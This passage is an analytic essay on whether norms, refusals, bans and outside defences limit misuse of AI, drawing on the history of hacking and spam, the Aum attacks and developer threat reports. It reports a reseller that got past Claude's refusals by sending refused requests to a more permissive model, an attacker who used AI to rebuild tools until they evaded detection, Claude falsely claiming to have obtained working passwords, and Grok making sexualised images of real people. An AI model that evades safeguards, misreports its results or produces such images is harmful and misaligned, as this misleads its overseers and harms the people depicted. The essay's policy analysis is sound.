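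The example also assumes that newcomers resemble the people who already had access, which may be too optimistic. The first people able to do something dangerous are often professionals with shared training and careers to lose, while later ones could be anyone. Norms also probably deter half-hearted misusers first, leaving the most determined.

### How hacking became a trade

In the early 1980s, many people who broke into computers were curious amateurs, some of whom had an ethical code of looking around without causing damage. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines. Over the following decades, computer security became a profession with qualifications, emergency response teams and conferences. Its members came to expect one another to report a flaw privately before publishing it, and companies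 began paying "bug bounties" to people who reported flaws this way.

Over the same decades, breaking into computers became a criminal industry. Ransomware gangs, which lock up a victim's data and demand money to release it, collected about $1.25 billion in 2023, according to the analytics company Chainalysis. The profession's norms governed security researchers but had little effect on criminals. Some criminals even profit from those norms. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the attacker had broken into and extorted.

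Ransom payments then fell by about a third in 2024. Chainalysis attributed much of the drop to police action and to victims who refused to pay. If businesses come to expect one another not to pay, that expectation is also a norm, and it makes the crime less profitable even if criminals' attitudes stay the same.

### Why shame did not stop spam

In April 1994 two American lawyers, Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, advertised their services in thousands of discussion groups on Usenet, an early internet forum. This broke a norm that most regular users knew, and users responded with complaints that overwhelmed the lawyers' internet provider, which closed their account. Canter and Siegel said the advertisement had brought in plenty of business, and they wrote a book telling others how to do the same.

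Spammers need very few customers. In 2008, computer scientists in California infiltrated a spam network and tracked about 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. The emails led to 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.5 million sent. If a filter stops nine in ten of those emails, the spammer has to send ten times as many to make the same sales, whether or not he cares about the people who receive them.

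The security company Kaspersky estimates that spam made up nearly half of all email in 2024, down from more than four-fifths around 2009, partly because police and technology companies shut down large spam networks. Most people see little of what remains because filters catch it. The norm against spam probably explains why respectable companies offer an unsubscribe link, though laws also require one.

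### The cult that ignored the taboo

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult had carried out another deadly sarin attack in Matsumoto the year before. By then the taboo on chemical weapons restrained most governments, but it did not restrain a group whose leader was predicting the end of the world.

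Technical difficulty did restrain Aum. The group had trained scientists, a lot of money and several years to prepare, but it never produced sarin by the tonne as it had planned, and the sarin it used in Tokyo was impure and badly dispersed. It also tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin, but as far as investigators could tell, those attempts harmed nobody.

The taboo did not stop Aum, but other cults and terrorists may have considered such weapons and rejected them partly out of revulsion. Nobody can count those groups. Still, the Aum case suggests that when a group feels no revulsion, safety depends on how hard the attack is, and AI could make some of the steps easier.

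### What developers say they have caught

Most of the public evidence on how criminals and spies use AI comes from its developers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware written by AI. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few key decisions. Claude also made mistakes, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work.

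In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that this way of operating "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated". These actors included suspected state spies, extortion gangs and lone individuals, some of whom ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. One intruder used a single stolen credential to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026), Anthropic traced another set of attacks on governments and companies in three regions to several university students in Hunan, China.

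A group in Yemen used Claude to help write software for guided weapons, but a test of one rocket apparently failed, and Anthropic found no evidence that the group had built a working weapon.

These accounts are good evidence that AI has made some misusers more capable, but they can't show how common misuse is. Anthropic chose the most notable cases and writes that they "aren't typical misuse". It sees only the misuse of its own products, and it has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant. A developer that publishes nothing may have as much misuse, or more.

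### Counting abuse images

AI-made images of child sexual abuse are one of the few kinds of misuse that outside organisations count. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds such material online and works to have it removed. Its figures for 2025, in IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) and IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), imply very different trends:

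| What the IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that contained AI-made material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| AI-made images and videos together | About 7,000 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | Up about 260-fold |
| Still images | About 7,000 | 4,586 | Down about 35% |

The fall in still images did not last. The IWF assessed 6,310 of them as illegal in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The problem has almost certainly grown, but the measured rate of growth depends heavily on what one counts. One report can lead to hundreds of images, and analysts who spend more hours searching will usually find more.

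The IWF also helps run a service that lets British children ask for sexual images of themselves to be blocked. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) counts 420 reports involving suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These figures come from children who believe someone has faked a picture of them, so they depend less on how hard analysts search. But they may rise simply because more children hear about the service, and some of the fakes involved ordinary editing software instead of AI.

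American figures need even more careful interpretation. Companies in the United States report suspected abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Reports with some link to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The more than twentyfold rise in reports from 2024 to 2025 does not necessarily mean that misuse grew as much.

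Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and they contained nothing investigators could act on. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the 380,000 that Amazon sent in the first half of the year came from scanning its AI training data, where it found known images of real victims. Amazon said none of the material was AI-made. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) adds that Amazon deliberately set its scanner to over-report, which produced many false alarms.

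Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain, still roughly six times the total for 2024. Just over 7,000 of them, or about half of one per cent of the headline total, concerned users who had generated or possessed AI-made abuse images. These cases are far closer to what most people understand by AI misuse.

### Why there is no rate per user

Better detection can make recorded misuse rise while actual misuse falls. Suppose misuse of a chatbot halves, from 1,000 cases a year to 500, while its developer goes from catching 20% of cases to catching 60%. Recorded cases would then rise from 200 to 300.

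Account bans show how little such totals can reveal. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans in the second half of 2024, and Anthropic (2025) then reported a drop to 690,000. In the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), the total was 11.4 million:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
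| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Misuse of Claude is very unlikely to have fallen by more than a third and then risen sixteenfold. The first two reports describe bans for breaking Anthropic's usage policy, while the later ones also mention its terms of service and its rules about which countries it serves, so the 2026 total could include people who used Claude harmlessly from unsupported countries. The jump in successful appeals suggests that Anthropic was also banning more people by mistake, as one would expect if it had started applying broader criteria.

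The number of accounts can also far exceed the number of people or organisations behind them. According to unwire.hk, Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI used 5,380 fake accounts in ten days. Anthropic's (2026) study of malicious hacking over the year to March 2026 analysed 832 banned accounts. These may not be all the accounts it banned for hacking, but the figure suggests that serious attackers make up a very small part of the totals.

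Anthropic's transparency page doesn't give the number of users, so nobody can use it to calculate a ban rate per user. The IWF and NCMEC can't calculate a misuse rate either, because they don't know how many people use AI to make images. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of people using leading AI systems at 700 million or more a week, but says that systematic data on how common and severe criminal misuse is "remains limited". If the number of users doubled while misuse rose by half, misuse per user would fall by a quarter, but none of these series would show the decline.

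Fraud figures have the same problem. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, a third more than in 2023, from slightly fewer complaints. Those totals include every kind of online crime and don't separate cases that involved AI. AI may have made fraud more profitable, but the rise could also have several other explanations, such as criminals targeting richer victims.

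The data therefore can't show whether a smaller share of people misuse AI than before, but they are evidence against the stronger claim that total misuse is already declining. Several counts that don't depend on detection by developers are rising, and no major series shows a sustained fall.

### Developers as gatekeepers

If developers expect one another to refuse dangerous requests, ban abusive customers and release risky models in stages, people who want to misuse AI will have fewer tools to choose from, whether or not they agree with these norms.

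There is some evidence that safeguards reduce misuse. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic found no misuse of its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation. Anthropic credits the models' safeguards with making harmful hacking much harder. But these models were newer than the others, and Anthropic restricted access to some of them. The US government also restricted access for about two weeks in June by imposing export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). People therefore had fewer opportunities to misuse these models, which could explain part of why Anthropic found only one case.

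Determined users often turn to another model when one refuses them. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* (2026) describes a reseller that gave scientists access to Claude in a country Anthropic does not serve. In May, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. When Claude refused a request, the reseller's system automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the reseller returned within days under new identities.

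If four developers refuse to help a user misuse AI, the user can still turn to a fifth that will, provided its model is good enough. A norm of refusing such requests therefore limits misuse only as much as the least careful developer with a capable model does. Competition adds to misuse because a company can win some customers by refusing fewer requests.

Banning a user also doesn't stop tools that already run without the developer's model. According to unwire.hk, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, which let its operators avoid the court orders that Malian law requires. Anthropic believes he had links to the country's state security agency. The finished system ran on a local AI model, so it kept working after Anthropic closed his account. If his own government was the customer, disapproval from AI developers would matter little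 to him.

Norms may influence the scientists who used the reseller more than they influence an extortion gang, because scientists need journals, funders and colleagues. Anthropic could not establish that the scientists meant any harm. Within weeks the virus research was continuing, and Claude was helping to edit accounts of it that described the changes to the virus as removing functions instead of adding them. If the scientists chose that wording to make the work sound safer, they presumably expected someone to object.

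### What happened when Grok stopped refusing

At the end of December 2025, users of the social media site X began asking xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women so that they appeared nearly naked. Grok posted the results publicly, and some of them showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group defined "sexualised" broadly, so many of the images may have been legal.

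X first limited Grok's image tools on its site to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general opened investigations. In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters tested Grok again a few weeks later and found that it still often made sexualised pictures, even when they told it the person had not consented. OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's chatbots refused the same or very similar requests.

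Those refusals suggest that most large developers share a standard on this point, though laws and fear of bad publicity may explain that standard as well as any norm. But it did not restrain xAI, and other companies did little to enforce it. Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, and both companies kept them. Governments applied most of the pressure that led X to change course.

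Grok also made misuse effortless. Many of the people who typed those requests would probably never have looked for specialist software to fake a nude photograph. Refusals are likely to work best against these casual misusers, who give up when a tool refuses. Social norms may also work on them, because a teenager who thinks of faking a picture of a classmate usually cares what his friends would say.

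### The open-weight lag

Refusals and bans depend on the developer running the model on its own computers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and train it to stop refusing. The developer can't close that user's account or recall the copy. The IWF quotes an offender who was surprised at "just how uncensored" the technology was and who welcomed the chance to customise it. Britain has made it a crime to adapt a model to produce child sexual abuse images, so people who do this can be prosecuted even when no developer can ban them.

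Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. Suppose a developer gives a model that is very good at hacking to 1,000 vetted organisations, and six months later someone publishes an equally capable one. Millions of people can then obtain it at once. In the earlier arithmetic, access has grown at least a thousandfold, and no plausible change in attitudes over six months could make up for that.

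The gap may be wider for particular dangers. For example, developers of open-weight models can leave hazardous biology out of their training data. The largest models also need expensive hardware, which a state or a well-funded gang can afford but a bored teenager can't.

Distillation may also be narrowing the gap. Unwire.hk reports that Anthropic says Alibaba drew more than 151 million exchanges from Claude between May and July 2026. Alibaba's Qwen family includes many open-weight models. China's foreign ministry has called similar accusations from US agencies groundless. If Anthropic is right, a developer's restrictions on a capability can fail because a rival copies part of that capability and publishes the result without the same safeguards.

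### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for outside defences

Narayanan and Kapoor want the main defences against misuse to be outside the model. One reason, they argue in their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is that a model often cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A persuasive email might be part of a marketing campaign or an attempt to steal passwords, and the text alone may not reveal which. An email filter has more information, since it can check who sent the message and where its links lead.

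Their second essay calls this approach resilience, meaning a system's ability to withstand harm and adapt to it. It contrasts resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping a capability from people who would misuse it. They think that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single barrier, and that a society that had neglected its other defences would suffer more if that barrier broke.

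Computer security is their main example. Self-spreading programs like Morris's once caused billions of dollars in damage. Companies responded by improving browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically, fixing flaws faster and paying people to report them. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. For years, automated tools that anyone could download for free have found flaws on a scale no human could match. On balance, these tools helped defenders, who can examine their own systems more thoroughly than an outsider can.

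For biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in those controls. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so there are several chances to stop an attack. Aum Shinrikyo's failures support this view. These measures would work whether or not the attacker used AI.

They also worry about the drawbacks of strict control. A government might have to license releases and restrict open-weight models to keep powerful models from spreading, and it would face pressure to do the same with the next technology. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed most of those controls, and online banking and shopping came to depend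 on encryption.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede some of the weak points. When self-spreading programs first appeared, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies still have poor defences. Resilience requires many organisations to act together, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the government's record on it "underwhelming". Incentives are part of the difficulty, since a small hospital that skimps on security also exposes its patients and connected businesses.

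The September 2026 threat report describes a problem that their history of computer security does not settle. The suspected Russian espionage group had AI check whether security products could detect its tools, then rebuild them until they went undetected. Defenders could once slow an attacker by learning to recognise his tools. That works less well if he can replace them automatically, at least for defences that look for known threats. Defenders can automate their work too, but an attacker can still succeed if just one of his targets is slow to do so.

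Defences outside the model are also weaker when the harm begins as soon as the model produces its output. A filter can keep a fake nude picture off one website, but the person it shows may already have suffered, and she can't protect herself the way a software user can by installing an update. The most practical place to stop such a picture is often the model that makes it.

Narayanan and Kapoor see some value in controls on models. They accept that testing models before release, done well, could give defenders more time, and they call Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for letting defenders use Mythos first, important but insufficient. How much time defenders need depends on the harm. A spam filter can miss one message in a thousand and still be excellent, but a DNA supplier with the same miss rate for dangerous orders could let through the one that leads to serious harm.
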